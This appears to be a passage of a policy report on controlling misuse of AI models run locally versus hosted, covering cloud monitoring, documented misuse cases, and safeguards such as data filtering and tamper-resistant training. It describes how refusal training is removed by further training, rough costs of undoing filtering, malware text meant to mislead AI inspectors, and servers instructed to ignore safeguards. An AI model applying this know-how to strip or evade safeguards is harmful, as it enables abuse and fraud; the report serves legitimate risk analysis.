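The table shows which of the nine controls the company involved can normally use in each of the five arrangements described at the start. The company may choose not to use all of them.

| Control | Closed model hosted by its developer | Open-weight model hosted by a company | Open-weight model on rented chips | Vendor-installed model on a device | Open-weight model on the user's own hardware, offline |
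|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and tiered access | Yes | Yes | For the rental account | Through a device or user account, if the vendor requires one | None |
| Usage limits | Yes | Yes | On the number of chips, not on requests | If the vendor builds them in | None |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Yes | If the host adds them | Only if the customer adds them | If the vendor builds them in | Only if the user adds them |
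| Rerouting to a weaker model | Yes | Yes, if the host offers one | Only if the customer sets it up | If the vendor builds it in | Only if the user sets it up |
| Analysis across conversations | Yes, if it keeps records | Yes, if it keeps records | Of payments and chip use, not normally of text | Only of data the device sends back | None |
| Human review | Yes | Yes | Not normally of conversations | Only of data the device sends back | None |
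| Suspension | Yes | Yes, but users can switch hosts | Yes, but the customer can rent elsewhere | Of the feature, if the vendor allows for this | None |
| Reports to police or other companies | Yes | Yes | About the account and its chip use | Only about what the vendor can see | None |
| Correction or withdrawal of the model | Yes | On the host's own servers | The customer decides | Yes, when the device receives an update | None |

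A company that hosts an open-weight model can apply every control that a closed developer can. But its users have more alternatives, because a competitor can offer the same model with fewer filters. Blocking someone from all hosted versions would require every host to recognise and refuse them, and they could still download the weights and run the model themselves.

A company that rents out chips knows who is paying and how much hardware they use. But if the customer runs a public chatbot on the chips, the rental company may not know who uses the chatbot.

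A vendor that installs a model on users' devices loses most of its monitoring but can still correct mistakes. Google, for example, can replace Gemini Nano through a Chrome update. If the model starts giving dangerous answers, Google can fix it without reading anyone's conversations, but someone has to report the problem. A computer that stays offline keeps the old version.

Someone running downloaded weights offline controls everything on the machine. They can add a filter to protect children or employees, and they can remove it. The model may still refuse some requests because of how its developer trained it, but they can weaken those refusals with further training. A download site can delete the model from its servers, but this doesn't affect copies people already have.

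### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari sorts twenty ways to govern AI models in use into three groups. Six monitor use, for example by counting tokens or identifying customers. Seven verify that a report about a model is true, and seven enforce limits, including filters and an off-switch. Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty as "currently deployable" because at least one major provider already uses the necessary technical components commercially.

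All seven enforcement mechanisms are among the fifteen. The other five include measuring the energy used by each request and producing a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular answer. Ansari also says attested inference in protected hardware is a few years away. Apple and Meta already run consumer services of this kind, but the study covered the interfaces that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offer to developers and businesses.

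A "deployable" rating shows only that a control's components exist, not that it works against someone trying to defeat it. Ansari therefore assesses each mechanism across three levels of attacker ability and four roles: the model's developer, the company offering it, the user and someone who modifies it. Output filters are adequate in two of the twelve combinations, partly effective in five and inadequate in five. No mechanism is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Further training can remove protections inside the model, although a host could still check accounts and limit requests.

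A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, matching the first rating on five and differing by one step on the other two. The ratings look reasonably consistent, but seven is a small sample.

Ansari rates only models that commercial providers serve, and calls the exclusion of local deployment a "coverage limitation." The figure of fifteen out of twenty therefore describes how much a cooperative provider could do with existing technology. An outsider can impose almost none of these mechanisms on an offline user.

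### Monitoring by cloud companies

Outside a hosted service, another company controls the hardware only when the chips are rented. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider three ways cloud companies could look for misuse of rented chips: checking customers' identities, monitoring what customers do with their models, and looking for unusual patterns of computing. They are doubtful about all three. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company runs one of the largest clouds.

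Identity checks would resemble the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. They could stop a known criminal from renting chips under their own name, but they wouldn't reveal what a customer does with the chips. Critics also argue that the checks would conflict with privacy rules.

Monitoring content would reveal more. If the cloud company runs the model for its customers, it could scan requests automatically and keep records only when a very precise classifier detects something like work on a pathogen. This is much harder when customers run their own software on rented chips. Scanning might have to happen inside protected hardware, so that the cloud company learned of serious matches and nothing else. Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable, even with that technology. Businesses often rent private machines because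 they don't want the owner to inspect their data, and they could move to a competitor that promises not to.

The third method looks for misuse that needs a lot of computing, such as an AI agent searching code for vulnerabilities. A cloud company could notice a sudden rise in use without reading any text. Goemans and colleagues aren't sure that such misuse would stand out, and the earlier worked example supports their doubt. A B200 running 64 conversations at once could generate about 3,400 tokens per second with a 32-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 100 million tokens, the budget AISI allows for one cyber test, would take:

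100,000,000 ÷ 3,400 ≈ 29,400 seconds ≈ 8.2 hours

At $2.60 an hour, that costs about $21. Real speeds would be lower and a larger model would need more chips, but a cloud company would struggle to distinguish this from an ordinary day's computing.

Goemans and colleagues think the methods look most promising in combination. A cloud company might inspect a customer's records only if a classifier flagged dangerous content, computing use rose sharply and the customer had no known legitimate reason for either. Two checks that each wrongly flagged 1% of customers would both flag only one in 10,000 by mistake if their errors were independent, but in practice the errors would often coincide. For example, a security firm testing its clients' software would produce both suspicious text and heavy computing use, so the cloud company would need to know enough about the firm's work to recognize it as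 legitimate.

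## Evidence on misuse of locally run models

The clearest evidence that people misuse AI on their own devices concerns sexual images of children. In most documented cases of fraud and AI-assisted malware, the model ran on someone else's server. The evidence on biological weapons comes from tests rather than from known attacks. These records are a poor guide to how common local misuse is, because no provider can monitor an offline model.

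### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of such abuse as realistic in 2025, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. Its analysts put 65% of the AI-generated videos in the most severe category, compared with 43% of the non-AI criminal videos they saw.

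Videos appear to account for all of the growth. *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026) puts the increase in the total at 14%, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024. If the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counted both years the same way, still images fell by about a third, to 4,586. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* page cautions that the video count depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, and notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025.

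These figures count what people posted and don't record where they made it. The evidence for local production comes from offenders' forums. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source models that run on the user's own machine "the tool of choice" for these offenders. Some dark-web forums advise members against hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and ban members who try to use them for this purpose, because a provider could keep records and identify the user. In December 2025, one forum offered 202 models for making abuse images, including some that generate likenesses of known victims. Many such models are small add-on files that work offline.

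The forums attract people who care a lot about anonymity, so other offenders may behave differently. The charity also found AI-generated abuse images on public chatbot services, which run on their operators' servers.

One US prosecution shows how misuse of a locally run model can come to light. In May 2024, the Department of Justice charged a Wisconsin man with producing thousands of images of this kind with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. Investigators found the images on his devices, and he appears to have run the model there too. They learned of him because Instagram reported his account, from which he had allegedly sent images to a 15-year-old boy, and no company would have had anything to report if he had never sent any.

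### Fraud and sexual images of adults

Nothing in a scam message shows which model wrote it, so most documented cases come from the providers whose models the scammers used. OpenAI, for example, has described scam operations in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that used ChatGPT. OpenAI could discover these operations only because they used a hosted model.

Criminals can also buy access to an unrestricted chatbot without running a model themselves. WormGPT, which appeared in 2023 and helped its customers write fraudulent emails, was reportedly based on the open-weight model GPT-J. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks found newer chatbots sold under the same name, including one that used xAI's hosted Grok and another that used the open-weight model Mixtral. These cases show criminals using open-weight models, but not fraudsters running them on their own laptops.

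Most of the well-known cases of sexual images made without consent also involve hosted tools. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok made many sexualised images of real women before xAI restricted the feature. "Nudify" apps and bots on the messaging service Telegram usually generate images on their operators' servers. In South Korea in 2024, Telegram networks spread thousands of fake sexual images of people at more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. Over 80% of those arrested were teenagers, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, and they may have had neither the hardware nor the skill to run a model at home.

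In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute led by Will Hawkins found nearly 35,000 downloadable files that adapt image models to imitate particular people, 96% of them women. People had downloaded the files almost 15 million times. Such files can be used on a gaming computer, on rented chips or through a website's image generator, so the downloads don't show how many images people made locally.

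### Malware that calls a language model

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known ransomware powered by AI. Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment. The program, which ESET named PromptLock, used OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B through Ollama to write some of its code as it ran. Researchers at New York University then recognised it as their own prototype, which ESET had found after they uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, a site where people check suspicious files. PromptLock had no known victims.

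Later threat reports mostly describe malware that relies on hosted models. Google's Threat Intelligence Group listed five malware families with AI features in November 2025, including PromptLock, and no other was built around a locally run model:

- PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian military hackers used against Ukraine, sent its requests to an open-weight Qwen model on a service run by Hugging Face.
- PROMPTFLUX, which seemed to be experimental, called Google's own Gemini. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.
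- QUIETVAULT stole passwords and other secrets with the help of AI tools already installed on the victim's computer. Such tools usually send their requests to a hosted model.
- FRUITSHELL contained text meant to mislead AI systems that inspect malware, so it needed no model of its own.

Model size probably explains much of this pattern. At 4 bits per weight, GPT-OSS-20B takes up more than 10 GB, and many victims' computers couldn't run it at a useful speed. Malware that downloaded it would also be easy to notice. An attacker could avoid both problems by putting the model on a rented server.

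### What GLM-5.3 can do and what it needs

The strongest evidence on hacking with an open-weight model comes from an experiment in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), which tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. The model turned fixes that Mozilla had published, but not yet delivered to users, into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed.

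The $1,000 figure excludes most of the experiment's cost. Ament and colleagues, who did the work for Epoch AI, spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including early tests and building a realistic environment. The six successful attacks account for about $6,000 of that. An attacker would also have to pay some of the other costs, though probably not all.

Ament and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 on providers' services. They presented their requests as a security exercise, and none of the providers, including Z.ai, refused. The result shows what GLM-5.3 can do, but not that anyone has done it on their own hardware.

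Running the model privately takes far more than a laptop. vLLM's *GLM-5.3* page lists about 743 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active, and recommends a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips for the standard 8-bit version. A server with eight B200s would also work. At the B200 rental price used earlier, renting one for the 48 hours that Ament and colleagues allowed per attempt would cost:

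8 chips × $2.60 an hour × 48 hours ≈ $1,000

That matches the cost of the hosted attacks, if one server could do the same work in that time. An attacker could therefore avoid the companies that host the model without necessarily paying more.

A powerful desktop can run a compressed version of GLM 5.3. *GLM 5.3 MLX*, a set of versions for Apple computers, lists the smallest at 322 GB, which fits on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory. This version averages 3.4 bits per weight, so the chip would read about 17 GB for each token and produce at most 49 tokens per second. Generating the 100 million tokens of an AISI cyber test would take at least 24 days. Mozilla now updates Firefox every week, so an attack that needed this many tokens would usually come too late. Compression might also make the model less capable.

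#### Signs of real attacks

There is little evidence of criminals using these models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the safeguards of GLM-5.2, the previous version. These discussions show that hackers were interested in the model, but not that they had carried out a successful attack with it.

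Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But an open-source agent program can call a hosted model as easily as a local one, so the finding doesn't show where the model ran.

By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, attributes this observation to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought it weakened the case for banning open models. Later that month, a wave of serious software flaws came to light, including two in the programming language PHP. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI "started to materialize". The PHP flaws are weak evidence about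 open models because security researchers found them using models from OpenAI and Google (The Next Web, October 2026, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*).

### Servers left open to the internet

Criminals can also use a model on hardware that belongs to someone else. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama servers in 130 countries. The scans ran for 293 days and recorded 7.23 million observations.

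Far fewer servers were open at any one time. The scans averaged about 24,700 observations a day, so if they recorded each server once a day, roughly that many were reachable on a typical day. The scan by Xu and colleagues found a number of the same order of magnitude. More than a third of the servers in the SentinelLABS survey appeared only once. Home internet addresses also change, so one computer could count as several servers.

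A stable core of about 23,000 servers, or 13% of the total, produced 76% of the observations. That is an average of around 240 observations per server, which suggests that many were open for most of the survey.

Some descriptions of the survey overstate its data. The Hacker News (2026) writes that the "vast majority" of the exposed servers are in China, but gives their share as just over 30%. SentinelLABS describes 48% of the servers as able to call tools, meaning that the model can ask other software to do things such as run code. Ollama reports this ability when a model supports it, whether or not the owner has connected any tools, so a stranger could probably run code or open files through far fewer of the servers.

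The survey is also unclear about how many of these servers were in people's homes. Under one classification, 56% were on the kind of networks that serve homes and small businesses. Under another, 32% were on home and telecom networks, 32% were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, and 16% had no label.

At least 201 of the servers had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. That is about 0.1% of the total, though the researchers could see only some servers' instructions. Removing safeguards doesn't prove harmful intent, because a novelist or a security researcher might do it too.

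The survey shows an opportunity for misuse, but it did not record what strangers asked the models to do. In January 2026, the security firm Pillar Security provided some separate evidence that criminals take this opportunity, describing a group that searched for exposed AI servers and resold access to them. Most exposed servers would be of limited use for advanced hacking, because the most common models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, but they could still write spam using electricity the owner pays for.

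### Biological weapons

There appears to be no public case of someone preparing a biological attack with a locally run model. In August 2025, before releasing its GPT-OSS models, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone could make them. Eric Wallace and colleagues trained the larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, to be as good as possible at biological tasks and let it search the web. It did worse than o3, OpenAI's hosted model, and only slightly better than other open-weight models. OpenAI ran the test on its own servers, though the model also fits on a high-end laptop.

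The company had an interest in finding its model safe to release, and the result is over a year old. Exam-style tests also don't show whether a person could do laboratory work with a model's help.

In mid-2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a laboratory trial of hosted language models. It randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the models and the internet, or the internet alone, for tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference of about one person. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

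So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a useful benefit. It also doesn't show what experts could do, or how much help the models of late 2026 would give. The best open-weight models have since overtaken GPT-5, which came out as the trial was ending. People can now download models at least as capable overall as those in the trial, although the largest do not fit on an ordinary computer.

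### Why few known cases do not mean few cases

The table sorts the main cases by where the model ran.

| Harm | Case | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Dark-web forums | Mostly on offenders' own computers |
| Sexual images of children | Wisconsin prosecution | Apparently on the defendant's own computer |
| Sexual images of adults | Grok | On the provider's service |
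| Sexual images of adults | Nudify apps and Telegram accounts | Usually on the operators' servers |
| Fraud | Scams reported by OpenAI | On the provider's service |
| Fraud | WormGPT and its successors | On a seller's or provider's service |
| Malware | PromptLock | On hardware the attacker controls, but only as a prototype |
| Malware | PROMPTSTEAL and PROMPTFLUX | On providers' services |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 experiment on Firefox | On providers' services |
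| Resale of stolen access | Exposed AI servers | On the victims' own or rented machines |

It would be easy to conclude that criminals rarely run models themselves. But OpenAI and Google can detect misuse of their own services and publish reports about it, while nobody is in a position to do the same for offline models. The number of documented cases depends on how often someone notices:

actual cases = documented cases ÷ share of cases that someone documents

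Local misuse could be as common as hosted misuse even if almost all documented cases involve hosted models. Suppose 95 of 100 documented cases involve hosted models and five involve local ones. If providers document 20% of hosted misuse, there are 475 hosted cases in total. If police and researchers document only 1% of local misuse, there are 500 local cases. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

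How much misuse of local models goes undetected depends on the type of harm. People who share child abuse images leave evidence online, and malware leaves files on victims' computers. A fraudster's messages reach the victims but don't reveal where the model ran. Someone who asks an offline model for advice may leave no trace outside their own device. The evidence about child abuse images may therefore be stronger partly because offenders share them.

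The lack of evidence doesn't show that local misuse is common either. Hosted models are more capable and easier to use, and many criminals may not think they need to hide from the provider. The Russian operators described earlier used ChatGPT even for their progress reports.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

A crime committed with a local model doesn't by itself show that local models make crime worse. The offender might have done the same thing with a search engine, older software or a hosted model. Marginal risk is the part of the harm that would not otherwise have happened:

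marginal risk = expected harm with the model available − expected harm without it

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a framework for assessing the misuse risk of open models. Researchers should specify the threat, then establish how much harm already occurs without open models and how well existing defences work. They should then look for evidence of additional harm, state their assumptions and consider whether defences can adapt. Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the earlier studies they assessed fell short of this standard.

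The answer also depends on whether the comparison rules out only running the model privately or publishing its weights at all. If a criminal couldn't run GLM-5.3 privately, they might still use a hosted copy. If Z.ai had never published the weights, other companies couldn't host it either, and the criminal would have to use Z.ai's service or another model.

#### Sexual images of children

Local image models probably add to this harm. Making a realistic fake video without AI took skill and a lot of time. The forum members described earlier avoid hosted models because they fear being identified. Some hosted services have weak filters, but a provider can fix the filters or ban users who misuse the service.

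The rise in videos from 13 to 3,443 fits this explanation because it happened as open video models spread. It is not a precise measure of the effect, since analysts may also have changed where they searched. The Internet Watch Foundation finds no evidence that AI images reduce harm, although some people might otherwise have looked at photographs of real abuse. Offenders also train models on photographs of real victims. The evidence therefore suggests that locally run models add risk, but it is not enough to estimate how much.

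#### Exploits from published fixes

The case for added risk is weaker here because closed models could do similar work first. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. Anthropic's public models could also build some, but only with their safeguards switched off, which an ordinary attacker could not do. By contrast, several companies offered GLM-5.3, and none of those in the Firefox experiment refused.

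Publishing the weights therefore probably made this ability available to more people. Epoch AI estimates that closed models had reached a similar level about six to seven months earlier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge that the model significantly increases what malicious actors can do. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the Firefox experiment also supports their judgment.

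That experiment used only hosted copies of the model, so running it locally added nothing. Running it locally would matter more if the hosts started refusing such requests, since an attacker could then run the model on a rented server for a similar price.

Greater ability to attack may not lead to more successful attacks, because defenders can also use GLM-5.3 to find and fix flaws, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side benefits more. Showing that the model has increased harm would require evidence of attacks that criminals could not have carried out without it.

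## Safeguards built into the model or the device

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can no longer filter prompts or close accounts. Any lasting protection must be built into the weights or come from the decision about when to publish them. A company that installs a model on its customers' devices can also use the operating system to limit misuse. These measures can make misuse slower or more expensive, but none reliably stops someone with skill, money and time.

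Most chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove this refusal training by training the model further.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. If the developer removes the documents on a dangerous subject beforehand, the model has no hidden knowledge of that subject to uncover later, so anyone who wanted it to have that knowledge would have to teach it.

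O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from all the text. For the others, the researchers first removed documents related to biological weapons. A program searched every document for words from a list, such as "pathogen", and flagged about 8% of the documents. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, while a milder one used a classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last part of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

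The researchers then asked the models about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without a list of possible answers. Their scores on other subjects did not fall.

The filtered models also resisted later training when the researchers trained them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, in 10,000 weight updates. They resisted it more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those methods but did not restore the missing biology knowledge in the filtered models.

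The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. An agent that searches the web could find such passages itself, although a person could too. Adding "circuit breaking", which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, largely prevented the models from using a supplied passage. But no model withstood further training when combined with a supplied passage.

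#### What it costs to undo

Ten thousand steps is not much computing. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations

A current datacenter chip working at a third of its top speed could do this in about ten hours. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost at about $50 for someone who already has suitable text.

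Getting that text may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues used a harmless substitute that, together with related tests, had cost its makers over $200,000. Collecting dangerous material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Filtering is therefore a bigger obstacle to a beginner than to a specialist who already knows what the model lacks.

Filtering training data is a weaker obstacle when the missing data are easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues tested protein models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins, and the difference grew with model size. But retraining on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for about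 $80 or less, even in the largest model. An attacker could get protein sequences from public databases.

How much a developer removes also matters. Before training its GPT-OSS models, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the larger model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model whose training data had not been reduced this way. Half the material on a subject may be enough to learn from, so this result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

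Removing nearly everything from datasets this large is difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the remaining data as obstacles.

### Training a model to resist alteration

Developers can also try to train a model so that later changes don't restore harmful behaviour. One approach simulates an attacker during training. The developer repeatedly alters a copy of the model in harmful ways, then adjusts the original so that those alterations work less well. Another scrambles the internal patterns the model uses to produce harmful answers.

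Such methods tend to perform better in their developers' tests than in other researchers' tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, reports that developers often claim resistance to thousands of training examples or more. In tests by other researchers, the best methods lasted only several hundred training steps.

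*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, is also discouraging. It tested nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra protection. The researchers searched for the settings that most damaged each model's safeguards, because a defence can seem strong when the attacker chose poor settings. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing one). An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, the broad exam mentioned earlier. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most damaging attack.

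One protected version of Llama 3 8B lowered the worst score by 0.12. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the ordinary version and about 10% for guessing. A developer is unlikely to publish a model that has lost so much of its ability.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. Most of the 21 models in the main comparison had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but early tests at 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

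The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After some tuning, one defence cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a business that accidentally weakens a model's safeguards while adapting the model to its own work, which can happen even with harmless training data. The defence offers little protection against someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

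#### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Resistance may last longer if developers build it in from the start. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on text after removing most medical documents from it. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

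They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match one trained on unfiltered data. At 1 billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while the suppressed model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At 113 million parameters, the suppressed model needed only three times as many. The loss of general ability was small.

The trend is promising, but the absolute barrier is tiny. Processing 2.09 million tokens with a model of this size takes less than a minute on one datacenter chip, by the same formula as before. The suppressed model did remain somewhat worse at medical questions even after it caught up on medical text. Nobody yet knows whether the advantage keeps growing in models hundreds of times larger.

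### Testing the altered model before release

A developer can alter a model before releasing it to find out how dangerous it could become. Testing only whether the finished model refuses harmful requests would miss this risk, because a determined misuser would alter the model first.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-OSS-120B, whose biology results appeared earlier, are an example of this. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not train such a model from scratch. They took the attacker's role and modified the model using OpenAI's own training methods. Besides the biology version, they made a version that almost never refused requests and another trained on practice security exercises to be as good as possible at hacking.

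OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that before release, the company asked whether an attacker could alter the model enough to reach the "High" risk level in OpenAI's safety rules, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level, and the biology results showed only a slight advance.

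In the comparison with other open models, the researchers gave GPT-OSS extra training but left its competitors as they were. With the same training, those models might have done better, in which case GPT-OSS would have added even less.

But comparing each model only with those already available can let risk build up. If ten developers in turn each published a model that was 5% better at a dangerous task than the last, every release would look minor. The tenth would be about 63% better than the starting point:

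1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

A fixed limit, like the one in OpenAI's first question, avoids this problem. Neither question can cover attack methods that people invent after the release, when the developer can no longer recall the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also states that it is still unclear how best to estimate a model's worst behaviour after realistic tampering.

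#### What other developers report

Few developers have reported tests like OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for ten popular families of open-weight models released in 2025, as of that October. Six mentioned removing or selecting data for safety, but only GPT-OSS's documents reported tests of a deliberately altered version. None mentioned training against alteration or a staged release. Some developers may have taken such steps without reporting them, and the survey is now over a year old.

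Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, helped write *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework argues that open-weight developers should set stricter limits before release than hosted services do, because they can't rely on later monitoring or blocking to reduce the risk. It appeared in November, after Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights. It shows what some of the company's staff consider good practice, but it isn't evidence that Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 this way.

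### Delaying or limiting release

A developer can offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Before publishing them, it can watch for unexpected misuse, improve its tests and still decide to keep the weights private. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, when it published four sizes of the model over nine months, starting with the smallest.

Meta's Muse Spark may be a recent example of a delayed open-weight release. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta was keeping the model mainly for its own products, unlike its earlier open-weight models. By 1 December, Amazon (2026) was listing a model called Muse Spark Open among its open-weight competitors. The name suggests a delay of less than eight months, though the open version may differ from the original.

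Meta tested the hosted version of Muse Spark for catastrophic risks and for resistance to jailbreaks and misuse as an agent. Jailbreak tests like these provide little evidence about how safe a downloadable version would be, because someone who can retrain the model can remove its safeguards without a jailbreak prompt.

A delay is most useful when defenders can use the time. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, software makers can use it to fix their products before attackers get their own copies. A few months would help much less against a biological threat that requires new vaccines. The benefit also disappears if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

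Developers can also release only part of a model. In a "split" deployment, that part runs on the user's device and the rest runs on the developer's server, so the user never has the complete weights. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Split deployment is also slow, since generating each token requires an exchange with the server. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, the user could get at most 20 tokens per second, however fast their computer was. The model also wouldn't work offline, and offline use is one of the main reasons to run a model locally.

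A developer could instead tie a model to approved chips, but the necessary hardware would be a barrier for many users and smaller developers.

### What an operating system can enforce

A company that controls both the model and the operating system can put safeguards around the weights. Apple, for example, lets other companies' apps use its on-device model through the operating system's Foundation Models framework. The app sends the prompt to the framework, which checks it, runs the model and checks the answer. If either check finds prohibited content, the app receives an error. Apple lets developers relax these checks for some tasks that transform existing text, since a summary of a news story about a murder has to mention the murder.

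Signed software makes these filters harder to remove. Apple attaches a digital signature to the operating system, and the iPhone checks it at startup. An ordinary app can't replace the system's model or switch off its filters. Apple can also correct the model and the filters through an update.

Age settings adapt a device's safeguards to its user. A parent can use Apple's Screen Time to turn off features such as image creation and writing tools, and lock the choice with a passcode. A child's iPhone can also detect nude images and blur them in Messages. This check examines the image itself, so it can work whichever model made the image.

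Extending such checks to adults is much more controversial. In 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photos against a database of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Critics feared that governments would demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. The system would also have missed most newly generated images, because they wouldn't have been in the database.

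All these measures are weaker against an owner with full control of the device. A Mac's owner can turn off some of the system's protections, and anyone who copied the model's weights to another computer could run them without Apple's filters. Owners rarely have a reason to go to that trouble, because they can install a more capable open-weight model through Ollama. Operating-system safeguards work best when the user is not the owner, as with a child's phone or an employer's laptop.

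### Which harms each safeguard fits

Data filtering suits rare technical knowledge, because only a small share of the training text contains that knowledge. It doesn't suit general skills, because writing a fraudulent email takes the same ability as writing an honest business letter, and a developer can't remove that ability without ruining the model. Programming raises a similar problem, since finding a flaw to fix is much like finding one to exploit.

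Filtering also seems to work poorly against general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. O'Brien and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models trained on text without toxic content were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model can learn these tendencies without the removed documents because they don't depend on precise facts.

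The table matches the safeguards to the harms discussed in this and the previous section.

| Harm | Most suitable safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Filtering specialist text, then testing an altered model before release | An expert can supply the missing information |
| Hacking | Testing before release and a delay that lets defenders fix flaws | Another developer may publish a similar model sooner |
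| Sexual images of children | Excluding sexual images from training data | Offenders can restore the ability with small add-on files |
| Fraudulent messages | None of these | The model needs only ordinary writing skills |
| Children receiving unsuitable answers | Filters and age settings in the operating system | The child may use another device |
| Accidental loss of safeguards when a business adapts a model | Training against alteration | Stronger retraining still removes them |

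## Where laws can apply, and the argument over restricting local models

Lawmakers can regulate the companies that make chips, rent out computers, train models and distribute weights. Once someone has a model on their own laptop, the main law that still applies is criminal law, which can be enforced only if somebody discovers the crime. The argument over restricting local models is therefore largely about what developers should have to do before they publish weights.

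| Point in the supply chain | Main measures | Effect on a person with a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export controls; proposals for built-in monitoring | Some cards are harder to buy in certain countries |
| Cloud companies | Proposed identity checks | None, unless the person rents chips |
| Developers | EU AI Act; California and New York laws | May change which models are available |
| Download sites | Removal of illegal files | May make some models harder to find |
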